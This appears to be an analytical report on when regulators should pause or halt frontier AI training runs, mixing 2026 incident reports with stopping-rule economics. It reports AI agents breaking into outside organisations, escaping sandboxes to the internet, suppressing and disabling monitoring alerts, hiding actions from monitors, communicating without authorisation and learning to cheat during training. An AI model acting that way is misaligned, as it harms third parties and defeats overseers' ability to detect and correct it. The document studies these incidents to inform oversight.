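On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, which it had found by reviewing old evaluation runs. The break-ins happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Some of the break-ins went unreported for about three months, which counts against Anthropic's monitoring at the time. The review itself counts in Anthropic's favour, since a developer that never checked its old runs would have appeared to have a cleaner record.

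In a complaint filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of every incident it knows about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

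The incidents listed in the complaint include access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, apparently those of Australia's Medicare system. That would make the consequences more serious, but it isn't necessarily stronger evidence of incompetence. A regulator judging competence would need to know when the agents got in, when OpenAI noticed, and whether the company had already seen the same weakness elsewhere.

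The figure of 80 and Anthropic's three organisations cannot be used to rank the two companies, because the first counts losses of control and the second counts victims. Neither figure shows how many runs carried a similar risk. OpenAI has also been searching millions of past model outputs for misbehaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A more thorough search would produce a higher count even if the models' behaviour were the same.

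All these counts may be too low. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that it had discovered agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month without alerts is weak evidence of safety if agents can switch the alerts off.

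In reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI says that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If competent and incompetent developers have such incidents about equally often, an incident reveals little about which kind OpenAI is. But this defence does not show that OpenAI is competent. In the example, a competent developer is one whose stages bring society a net benefit, and there may currently be no such developer.

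### How to read a pause

Developers also reveal something about themselves by how they respond to trouble. They stopped or delayed work several times between July and September:

| What happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Early signs by late May; the break-in on 20 July | The break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The research model from 25 July; RL on models meant for release for two weeks; the largest RL run until 28 August |
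| Claude models breached three organisations, from April | During a review after the Hugging Face attack | 30 July | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks |
| OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra | By 7 August | 7 August | Parts of Astra's development and release, for several weeks |
| An OpenAI research model reached the internet, September | About 20 September | By 25 September | RL training and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days |
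| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on safety tests | During internal testing | 28 September | The planned October release |

OpenAI presented its August pause in RL training as its commitment to safety in action. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. OpenAI's account suggests that it paused because it was responsible, while Anthropic's suggests that OpenAI did so because it had lost control of its models. Twelve days after the Axios article, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its own RL work.

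A pause can be evidence for or against competence, because it usually reveals both that something went wrong and that the developer responded. Suppose, for illustration, that developers pause only after an incident, and that competent developers pause after 90% of incidents and incompetent ones after 30%. If the regulator already knows about the incident, the pause triples the odds that the developer is competent, and its reputation, which the incident had lowered from 0.6 to 0.27, recovers to 0.53. If the regulator does not know, it infers the incident from the pause, and the reputation falls from 0.6 to the same 0.53. If the regulator knows about the incident and the developer does not pause, the reputation drops to 0.05.

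The public knew about the Hugging Face attack weeks before OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. On these figures, the announcement should have improved the company's reputation, but not to its level before the attack. The blogger Zvi took a similar position in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, which discussed an earlier pause in OpenAI's internal use of a model. He praised the company for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but still thought the model might be fundamentally misaligned.

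A pause is better evidence of competence if an incompetent developer would have been reluctant to make it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued in August. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a sum any frontier developer could afford. That estimate excludes the cost of delaying OpenAI's models, which could be far higher.

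Developers sometimes stop a run when nothing has failed. OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August because the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and the company's own safety framework required stronger safeguards in that case. During the delay, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A stop like this is evidence that a developer follows its own rules, and it does not suggest that the developer's containment is weak.

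OpenAI learned more about its failures from the stop that followed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed past training and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a run that fed into the research model. It also found that training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating. These findings point to faults in how OpenAI trained the model, beyond the weaknesses in its test environment.

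About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run under new security requirements, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded with a broader pause than the one in August (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company contained this incident much faster than the one in July, which suggests that its monitoring had improved. But the escape also shows that, even after the August repairs, the company's isolation still depended on settings that staff could get wrong.

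OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of its own agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. A regulator relying on public information could not have checked the repairs before training resumed.

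On 22 October, at about the same time as the announcement, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

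The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the most favourable of these episodes for OpenAI. The company found the model's faults in testing, before customers could use it, and gave up a planned release as a result. But it had still trained a model that behaved worse than its predecessor, so the episode is better evidence of its competence at testing than at training.

After a pause, a regulator most needs to know whether the developer has understood and repaired the cause. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should try to trace the misbehaviour to particular RL runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address its causes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

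## Where to set the stopping threshold

In the example, a regulator that decides only once should set the threshold at a reputation of 0.6. A regulator that can decide again after each stage should set it slightly lower, because it can let a developer of doubtful competence start and then halt the run if an incident occurs. Deciding when to give up on something uncertain, when continuing also brings information, is an *optimal stopping* problem. Statisticians and economists have studied such problems since the 1940s, but mostly for batches of goods, machines and forests, where nobody involved knows the hidden quality. A developer knows something about its own competence, so the results below cover only part of the regulator's problem.

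### One more stage and the right to decide again

At each decision point, the regulator compares the value of stopping now with the value of allowing one more stage and then making the best decision it can. The value of continuing depends on later decisions, so the regulator starts the calculation at the end of the run and works backwards.

In the example, stopping is worth zero. The last stage can't inform any later decision, so the regulator allows it only if the developer's reputation is at least 0.6. Now consider the first stage, for a developer with a reputation near 0.6. A clean stage would lift it above 0.6 and an incident would drop it well below, so the regulator will allow the second stage only if the first is clean. If competent developers take care, the second stage adds 2 with probability 0.9p and subtracts 3 with probability 0.6(1 − p). Allowing the first stage is therefore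 worth

(5p − 3) + 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p) = 8.6p − 4.8,

which is zero at a reputation of about 0.558. A developer at 0.58 should be allowed to start, even though its first stage loses 0.1 on average. The chance of a second stage is worth about 0.29, because that stage goes ahead only if the first went well.

This leniency has limits. If the developer's reputation is below 0.5, even a clean first stage leaves it under 0.6, so the regulator would stop the run whatever happened. If the reputation is above about 0.857, the regulator would continue even after an incident. In both cases the regulator would not act on what it learns from the first stage, so that information should not affect the decision.

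The information is worth more when there is more to decide later. If the second stage is three times as large, with values of +6 and −9, allowing the first stage is worth 15.8p − 8.4 and the threshold falls to 0.532. The threshold cannot fall below 0.5, however large the second stage is.

A loss of 3 is mild compared with what governments fear from frontier AI. If a stage run by an incompetent developer causes a loss of 98 instead, the threshold without learning is 0.98. With learning and two stages of equal size, allowing the first is worth 160.6p − 156.8, so the threshold is 0.976. In odds, learning lowers the threshold by 16% in both examples, from 49 to about 41 here and from 1.5 to about 1.26 in the original. The percentage is the same because it depends only on how often each kind of developer gets through the first stage without an incident.

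When the possible loss is this large, lowering the required odds of competence by 16% makes little difference. The regulator can accept a 2.4% chance that the developer is incompetent, instead of 2%. A developer that starts at 0.6 would need nine clean stages to reach either threshold, but the regulator would not allow even the first. The threshold therefore depends far more on the estimate of how much harm an incompetent developer could do in one stage than on the value of learning.

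### Wald's two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald (1945) proposed in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* that an investigator should keep examining cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. For example, a factory inspector can test light bulbs from a batch one at a time, without fixing the number in advance. She accepts the batch if the evidence crosses one boundary, rejects it if the evidence crosses the other, and keeps testing in between. The boundaries depend on how often she is willing to accept a bad batch and how often she is willing to reject a good one.

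Suppose a regulator is willing to halt 10% of competent developers and clear 10% of incompetent ones. It multiplies the likelihood ratios from each stage. By Wald's standard approximation, it clears the developer when the product reaches 9 and halts it when the product falls to 1/9. The regulator would clear a developer whose first six stages were clean and halt one whose first two stages had incidents. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

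In a training run, the observations themselves can do harm. Testing a bulb from a bad batch costs no more than testing one from a good batch, but society loses 3 each time an incompetent developer runs a stage. With these boundaries, Wald's test would take about seven stages on average to reach a decision about an incompetent developer, and society would lose more than 20 in that time. The test would also allow another stage after a first incident, whereas the regulator in the two-stage example, starting from 0.6, should stop. A regulator that considered only error rates would therefore be too lenient.

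The upper boundary may still be useful if reviews are expensive, because the regulator could stop examining every stage once a developer's record is good enough. But Wald's test assumes that the hidden quality stays the same while evidence accumulates, which may not be true as models become more capable.

### Learning from breakdowns

In a bandit problem, each trial yields both a payoff and information. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies the choice between an older machine whose cost is known and a new one that may be good or bad. A bad machine breaks down more often, so each breakdown is bad news about the machine as well as a cost. The paper's example is Airbus, which chose conventional batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

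If a good machine never breaks down, the threshold has an exact formula. Let *s* be the yearly cost of the old machine, *h* the cost of a breakdown, *λ* the number of breakdowns a year if the new machine is bad, and *r* the yearly discount rate. Someone who ignores learning should use the new machine as long as the probability that it is *bad* is at most s/(λh). Someone who takes learning into account can accept a probability of up to

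(r + λ)s / [λ(rh + s)].

Suppose the old machine costs 1 a year, and a bad new one breaks down once every two years on average, costing 4 each time. The user should tolerate up to a 50% chance that the new machine is bad without learning, and up to a 92% chance with learning and a discount rate of 5%.

Learning has a much larger effect in this example than in the training example. A good machine goes on saving money indefinitely, while a bad one can be identified at its first breakdown, which costs only as much as running the old machine for four years. A frontier run, by contrast, has a limited number of stages, competent developers also have incidents, and the harm from the worst outcome could far exceed any value the run could produce. Keller and Rady also analyse the case where good machines sometimes break down. A threshold still exists in that case, but it no longer has a simple formula.

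The model is more useful for showing when a halt should happen. While the machine runs without a breakdown, the user's confidence in it slowly rises, further above the threshold for stopping. Only a breakdown can push that confidence below the threshold. So if a regulator was right to let a training run start, and the later stages are no more dangerous than the first, it should halt the run only immediately after an incident. This requires prompt incident reporting, and California's current 15-day deadline looks slow by that standard.

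In this model, the breakdown rate is fixed and everyone sees every breakdown. But a real developer can lower its incident rate by taking more care, and may be able to hide incidents.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The bandit model favours continuing because that produces the information. Environmental economists reached the opposite conclusion for cases where information arrives during a delay. Suppose a road through a forest would be worth 10, and the forest is equally likely to be worth nothing or 18. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who must decide today should build. If a survey next year will reveal the forest's value, the planner can wait, then build if the forest is worth nothing and keep it otherwise. Waiting is worth 14 on average, so it is better than building now unless the delay reduces that value by more than 4.

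Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a real case of this kind, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. The OECD uses the term *quasi-option value* for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, which is zero if the delay would reveal nothing.

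*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. They may then prefer to build now because waiting would leave them with too little in the meantime.

For a training run, this argument raises the threshold if the regulator would learn something about the developer during a delay. But both continuing and halting can be hard to reverse, so irreversibility does not always favour stopping. If a model copies its weights to outside servers, nobody may be able to get them back. A halt ends the run, although the developer could usually train another model later at considerable cost. A pause lets the regulator either resume the run or end it later, so the argument supports pausing more strongly than halting.

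### What else moves the threshold

The table shows how the threshold for the first of two equal stages changes when one assumption in the original example changes.

| Assumption | Threshold without learning | Threshold with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Competent developers take no care | 0.600 | 0.578 |
| The second stage counts for half as much because it comes later | 0.600 | 0.574 |
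| Catastrophe is the only warning | 0.600 | 0.594 |
| A third of the loss would happen even after a halt | 0.500 | 0.457 |

If competent developers take no care, a clean stage is weaker evidence of competence, so the regulator has less reason to allow a stage just to learn from it. Discounting also raises the threshold, because the benefit of learning comes later than the risk. In Keller and Rady's model, raising the discount rate from 5% to 50% lowers the acceptable probability of a bad machine from 92% to 67%.

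In the row on catastrophe, each stage brings a gain of 2, but a stage run by an incompetent developer also has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100. That stage is still worth −3 on average, but no contained incident warns the regulator. The right to stop later is then worth very little, because the regulator has no reason to use it until the catastrophe has happened. If the catastrophe would also end society's ability to make other valuable choices, the loss has to include the value of those choices. The case for letting a developer of doubtful competence continue so that the regulator can learn more therefore depends on small failures coming before large ones.

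Danger may also increase as the model becomes more capable. Suppose an incompetent developer's second stage is worth −9 instead of −3, while a competent developer's is still worth +2. The threshold for that stage rises to 0.82. A developer that starts with a reputation of 0.7 should be allowed the first stage, and completing it cleanly raises its reputation to 0.78. The developer would understandably complain if it were stopped after doing nothing wrong, but the regulator should still stop it before the second stage because its reputation is below the new threshold.

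The regulator may also be unsure of the developer's reputation. If it thinks 0.5 and 0.7 are equally plausible, it can use the average, 0.6, because its decision depends on the overall probability that the developer is competent. A more cautious regulator might instead judge each option by the worst plausible probability. In the two-stage example, this regulator would let a developer start if the plausible reputations ranged from 0.57 to 0.63, but not if they ranged from 0.5 to 0.7.

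*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) analyses this kind of caution in a model where a person can sample from an urn of unknown composition before betting on it. The person samples for longer as the range of plausible beliefs widens, but beyond a certain point the best choice is not to sample at all. An extremely cautious regulator could therefore choose not to gather evidence about the developers it knows least about.

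### Danger that continues during a pause

While it lasts, a halt prevents the risk of advancing to a stronger model, but the risk from the developer's existing model continues. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the terms *step hazard* and *state hazard* for these two risks, a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Step hazard depends on how much capability increases, while state hazard builds up with every month that the existing model remains in use. Slowing development therefore spreads the same step hazard over a longer period and adds months of state hazard.

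The threshold should count only the harm that a halt would prevent. Suppose society loses 3 with an incompetent developer, but 1 of that comes from the model the developer already holds and would be lost even after a halt. Stopping then avoids a loss of only 2, which is why the last row of the table starts from a threshold of 0.5. The developer is still just as dangerous, so the regulator may need to secure or delete the existing weights as well as stop the run.

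Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before launching AI that far surpasses human abilities. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

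Waiting can still be better if safety research lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths from other causes in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. By Bostrom's formula, if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. The best wait is about eight months at 10% a year, about two and a half years at 50%, and about 15 months at 90%. The wait is longest at intermediate rates because very slow research achieves too little to justify a delay, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk.

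Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the system itself, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who does not know how dangerous the system is but can test it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date. A regulator's stopping rule works the same way, but his tests measure the system's danger and do not separately assess the developer's competence.

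Bostrom's advice to develop quickly also depends on his model's assumption that catastrophe can happen only at launch. The Hugging Face break-in, though far from a catastrophe, happened before any launch. If training a more capable model is itself dangerous, as Gan's step hazard implies, a regulator may need to halt training before Bostrom would begin his pause.

The choice of whose interests to count matters even more. Bostrom's 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally gamble on a risk of a few percent, far below Bostrom's 97%. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does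 not by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers in his note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause when it matters. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance in a larger and riskier leap when training resumes. The example leaves out these harms by assuming that stopping causes society no loss. If stopping caused a loss of 0.25, the threshold without learning would fall from 0.6 to 0.55. Such losses are hard to estimate, and a developer facing a halt has a reason to exaggerate them.

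## What a halt prevents the regulator from learning

In the two-stage example, a regulator that learns from the first stage should not let a developer start if the developer's reputation is below about 0.558. Suppose 100 developers each have a reputation of 0.55. If that estimate is right, 55 of them are competent, but the regulator stops all 100 and so will have no later record that shows which 55.

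Halting is still correct on these numbers, because allowing the first stage would lose 0.25 per developer on average and the chance of a second stage would be worth only 0.18. But if the estimate is wrong and 70 of the 100 are competent, letting them start would have been worth 1.22 each, and the regulator's records would be the same as if the estimate were right.

### Settling on the wrong belief

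Economists call this problem *incomplete learning*. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a shop that can learn how customers respond to a price only by charging it. If the first few customers who see the higher of two prices happen to leave without buying, the shop may return to the lower price and never try the higher one again, although the higher one might earn more. Rothschild proved that this can happen even to a shop that follows the best possible plan, because another trial would cost more than the shop expects to gain from it. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended the result in 1988 to a much wider range of choices.

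The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the shop wrongly thinks the higher price is better, it charges that price and sees disappointing sales. Similarly, an incompetent developer keeps producing evidence of its incompetence if the regulator lets it continue, but a competent developer produces no new evidence once the regulator has halted it.

These mistakes can add up over a long run. Suppose developers start with a reputation of 0.7, and the regulator allows each new stage only if the reputation is at least 0.6. An incident in any of the first three stages then leads to a halt. If competent developers take care, the regulator halts 27% of them and 78% of incompetent developers. Out of 100 developers, it would halt about 19 competent and 24 incompetent ones, so more than two in five of the halted developers would be competent. A regulator that valued learning would be somewhat more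 lenient, but would still make some of these mistakes.

A halt ends one run, though, and the developer can later ask to start another. The mistake becomes permanent only if the developer's reputation stays the same in the meantime. Orders that expire, like those in the FRONTIER Act, make officials review the case again, but they will probably reach the same conclusion if the evidence hasn't changed.

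### What bail decisions reveal about missing evidence

The same gap makes it hard to check later whether the regulator's rule was a good one. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates this with bail. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. If the judge jails the defendant, the court never finds out whether they would have come back for trial. The released defendants are not a random sample, so their record does not show how the jailed ones would have behaved.

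Data on released defendants whose files resemble those of jailed ones may not fill the gap, because judges also react to things the files leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Two defendants with the same file may differ in the way that led the judge to jail one of them. A regulator that halts a developer partly because its engineers gave evasive answers would leave the same kind of gap.

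*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly solves this problem. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others do. The paper starts with the people whom lenient judges released, whose later behaviour was on record. It works out which of them an algorithm would have jailed to match a stricter judge's jailing rate, then compares the resulting crime rate with the stricter judge's. This comparison requires no guesses about anyone the lenient judges jailed.

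In one of the study's policy simulations, following the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. If these estimates are right, judges had been jailing many people who could safely have been released, and no one could have learned this from the ordinary court record.

A regulator of frontier AI could not easily repeat the exercise. The bail study had very many cases and many judges, while only a few companies attempt frontier runs. Governments may differ in how strict they are, but nobody assigns developers to them at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses newer statistical methods for data collected under the same decision system that researchers want to improve. Such methods can make better use of the available cases, but a regulator with five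 or six cases would still know little about the developers it had stopped and would have to examine them directly.

### When an audit can replace a stage

In the example so far, only running a stage can produce evidence. Suppose instead that the regulator can pause the run and audit the developer. The audit gives the same evidence as the first stage would have. Competent developers pass 90% of the time and incompetent ones 60%. The audit reduces the payoff by 0.05, and the pause uses up the time for the first stage, so only the second can follow.

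If the regulator allows the second stage only after a pass, the audit is worth

1.8p − 1.8(1 − p) − 0.05 = 3.6p − 1.85,

which is zero at a reputation of about 0.514. Running the first stage teaches the regulator just as much, so the two options differ only in their direct effects. The stage is worth 5p − 3 and the audit costs 0.05, which makes running better only above 0.59. The regulator should therefore halt below 0.514, pause and audit between 0.514 and 0.59, and let the developer run above 0.59.

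The audit removes almost all of the reason to run a loss-making stage just to learn from it. For a developer at 0.58, an audit gives the regulator the same information for half of what the first stage would lose on average. The audit also spares some developers from a halt, including all those at 0.55.

These results depend on how good the audit is and what the pause costs. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

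| Assumption | Halt below | Pause and audit | Run above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit gives the same evidence as a stage and costs 0.05 | 0.514 | 0.514 to 0.590 | 0.590 |
| The pause only postpones the first stage | 0.465 | 0.465 to 0.821 | 0.821 |
| The audit costs 0.25 | 0.558 | Never | 0.558 |
| 80% of incompetent developers pass | 0.558 | Never | 0.558 |
| An incompetent developer's stage loses 98 | 0.971 | 0.971 to 0.980 | 0.980 |
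| It loses 98, but only 1% of incompetent developers pass | 0.371 | 0.371 to 0.987 | 0.987 |

The second row is probably closer to a real pause, after which a developer can usually resume from a checkpoint and complete both stages. In that row, auditing is the best choice for a wide range of developers, including some who would have been allowed to start at once. The third and fourth rows show how easily an audit can become useless. If it costs more than about 0.21, or if it costs 0.05 but more than about 72% of incompetent developers pass, the regulator should choose between running and halting without an audit.

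The last two rows are the most relevant to governments that fear a catastrophe. When an incompetent developer can cause a loss of 98, an audit no better than one clean stage changes little, because too many incompetent developers pass it. An audit that caught 99% of incompetent developers would justify a pause for a developer with a reputation as low as 0.371. Running a stage to learn about such a developer would be unreasonable, because the stage would lose about 61 on average. So the greater the possible harm, the more the regulator should invest in evidence it can gather while the run is paused. Nobody has shown that an audit this accurate is possible for frontier AI.

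### What a pause can reveal about competence

The pauses in 2026 give some idea of what a real audit could use. OpenAI reviewed old training runs, had its own agents attack its defences and did smaller training runs, all without resuming the run it had stopped.

| Evidence available during a pause | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past runs, alerts and staff decisions | Whether the developer noticed earlier failures and understood them | Failures that nobody recorded, or that an agent concealed |
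| Security tests by outsiders or by the developer's own agents | Whether the defences hold against today's attackers | Whether they will hold against the stronger model that the run would produce |
| Saved checkpoints | When a fault first appeared, and which part of training may have caused it | Behaviour that only later training would create |
| Smaller training runs | Whether a proposed repair works at all | Faults that appear only in a large run |

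Records may be the most useful of these for judging competence, because they cover real failures from before the developer knew anyone would investigate. In the Hugging Face case, they showed that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and let a run continue. A thorough inquiry into the earlier stages might well have revealed more than another stage would.

Audits are worse at assessing conduct that depends on the pressure of a live run. An audit can show that engineers know how to respond to an alert, but not that they will stop an expensive run at three in the morning. A developer also has good reason to be unusually careful while auditors are present. Passing an audit is therefore better evidence that the developer can operate safely than that it will keep doing so after the auditors leave.

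If a halt order requires the developer to keep its checkpoints and records, investigators can still study them after the run has ended, and the findings would help the regulator decide about the developer's next run. But the developer has less to gain from a good result after a halt than during a pause, and may move its best engineers to other work. A regulator that wants to learn from a halt should therefore require the developer to finish the investigation as part of the order.

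### Waiting to learn or using AI to learn

Economists have debated a similar choice for society as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that an economy should adopt AI gradually. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the sectors with the least to lose should switch first.

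They illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. By their formula, the chance that a disaster will ever come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points a year faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

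In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, and a short delay sacrifices only a small share of the long-run benefits when those are very large. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

In the model, these delays depend on the assumption that people learn at the same speed however many sectors have switched to the technology, so waiting is as informative as using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave deliberate experiments to future work.

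Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people adopt AI. His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, but AI has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 per period. A planner who could not learn should not adopt AI, because each period would lose 0.2 on average. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw harmful AI, the second period is worth 0.7 on average, or 0.63 after a 10% discount. That outweighs the first period's loss, so the planner should adopt AI at once.

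If the planner cannot withdraw AI, harm discovered in the first period continues in the second, and full adoption loses 0.38 overall. Some early adoption can still be worthwhile. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should limit adoption to about 69%. If the chance is 26%, the planner should adopt AI at about 47% even if they would otherwise have avoided it, because the information gained is worth the risk.

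Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning". He expects it to work when laboratory conditions closely match those outside, as with drugs and building materials. It is less reliable when harm depends on how people change their behaviour, for example when students stop doing their own work. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, concludes that unless people are extremely worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it.

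Both models are about the harms of a widely used technology, and neither includes a developer who knows its own competence. Still, their disagreement helps to separate two things a regulator might learn during a pause. The regulator can learn about AI in general from outside research and other developers' runs, so it is plausible to assume that this kind of learning continues with time. It learns little about a particular developer just by waiting while that developer is idle. To learn about the developer's competence, it needs either another stage, as in Gans's model, or an audit, which corresponds to his lab learning.

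Reversibility also matters for a training run, but it can change from one stage to the next. Gans's argument for learning by doing is strongest while a model is weak and well contained, because the developer can stop and delete it if something goes wrong. The argument is much weaker once a model could copy itself to outside servers, because the regulator might then discover the developer's incompetence too late to help. Gans also assumes a limit on the damage that AI can do before the planner discovers it, and people who fear a catastrophe would reject that assumption.

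### Getting evidence at lower risk

A regulator can keep learning from borderline developers by giving them permission in steps, starting with work that could do little damage. Acemoglu and Lensman analyse a related policy, a *regulatory sandbox*, in which sectors with low potential damage can use the new technology freely while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage they cause. The regulator could similarly allow training runs for weaker models, or runs without internet access, and hold back more dangerous runs until it has seen the results.

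A developer could also do the first stage at a smaller scale. In the example, suppose the first stage is a tenth of its normal size, with a tenth of the gain or loss, and the second stage is unchanged. If the small stage is as informative as the full one, the threshold falls from 0.558 to about 0.512. But if incidents also become ten times rarer, the threshold rises to about 0.593, almost the same as with no learning.

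Whether a smaller run helps therefore depends on what causes the incidents. A small run can reveal a misconfigured network or a slow staff response, but it would be less likely to reveal a failure like the one at Hugging Face, which depended on many agents working together. A general limit on training speed would also leave time to examine each step, although it would not by itself distinguish between developers.

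A more controversial remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen developers from those below the threshold. A bank can do something similar by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. This solves the selective-labels problem because a random sample is typical of the group the bank would normally refuse.

This works much less well with a handful of AI companies. If 55% of developers at a given reputation are competent, the regulator should expect incidents in 23.5% of first stages, compared with 19% if 70% are competent. By the usual statistical standards, it would take more than 600 stages to tell these rates apart reliably. The regulator might learn from an occasional approval that a particular developer deserved a better reputation, but not whether the threshold was right.

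There is also an ethical objection. The regulator would be allowing a run that it expected to do more harm than good, and the people at risk would not have agreed to take part. Unlike patients in a drug trial, they could not opt out of the effects of an escaped model. A developer that lost the draw could also fairly complain that the regulator had let an equally doubtful rival go ahead.

Supporters could reply that every threshold exposes the public to some risk, and that a rule nobody can test may do hidden harm for years. This defence is reasonable when the run is just below the threshold and its worst outcome is small. In the original example, the first stage at a reputation of 0.55 loses 0.25 on average. If an incompetent developer could cause a loss of 98, the average loss would be 43, which no plausible gain in knowledge would justify.

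The regulator could instead conduct in-depth audits of a random sample of the developers it has halted. This would provide evidence about the missing group without exposing the public to another stage. Each audit would have to reveal much more than a single clean stage does, or the regulator would again need hundreds of cases. The law would also have to require developers to cooperate, since a developer that has already lost its run may see little benefit in opening its records.

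## How the prospect of a halt changes a developer's effort

A developer has more reason to impress the regulator while it can still lose its run than after it has lost it. So far, the example has assumed either that competent developers take care or that they don't. But taking care reduces the developer's payoff by 1, so it will take care in the first stage only if this raises its chance of permission for the second stage by enough to offset that loss. With the example's numbers, the threat of a halt leads only developers with middling reputations to take care.

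### Working to look able

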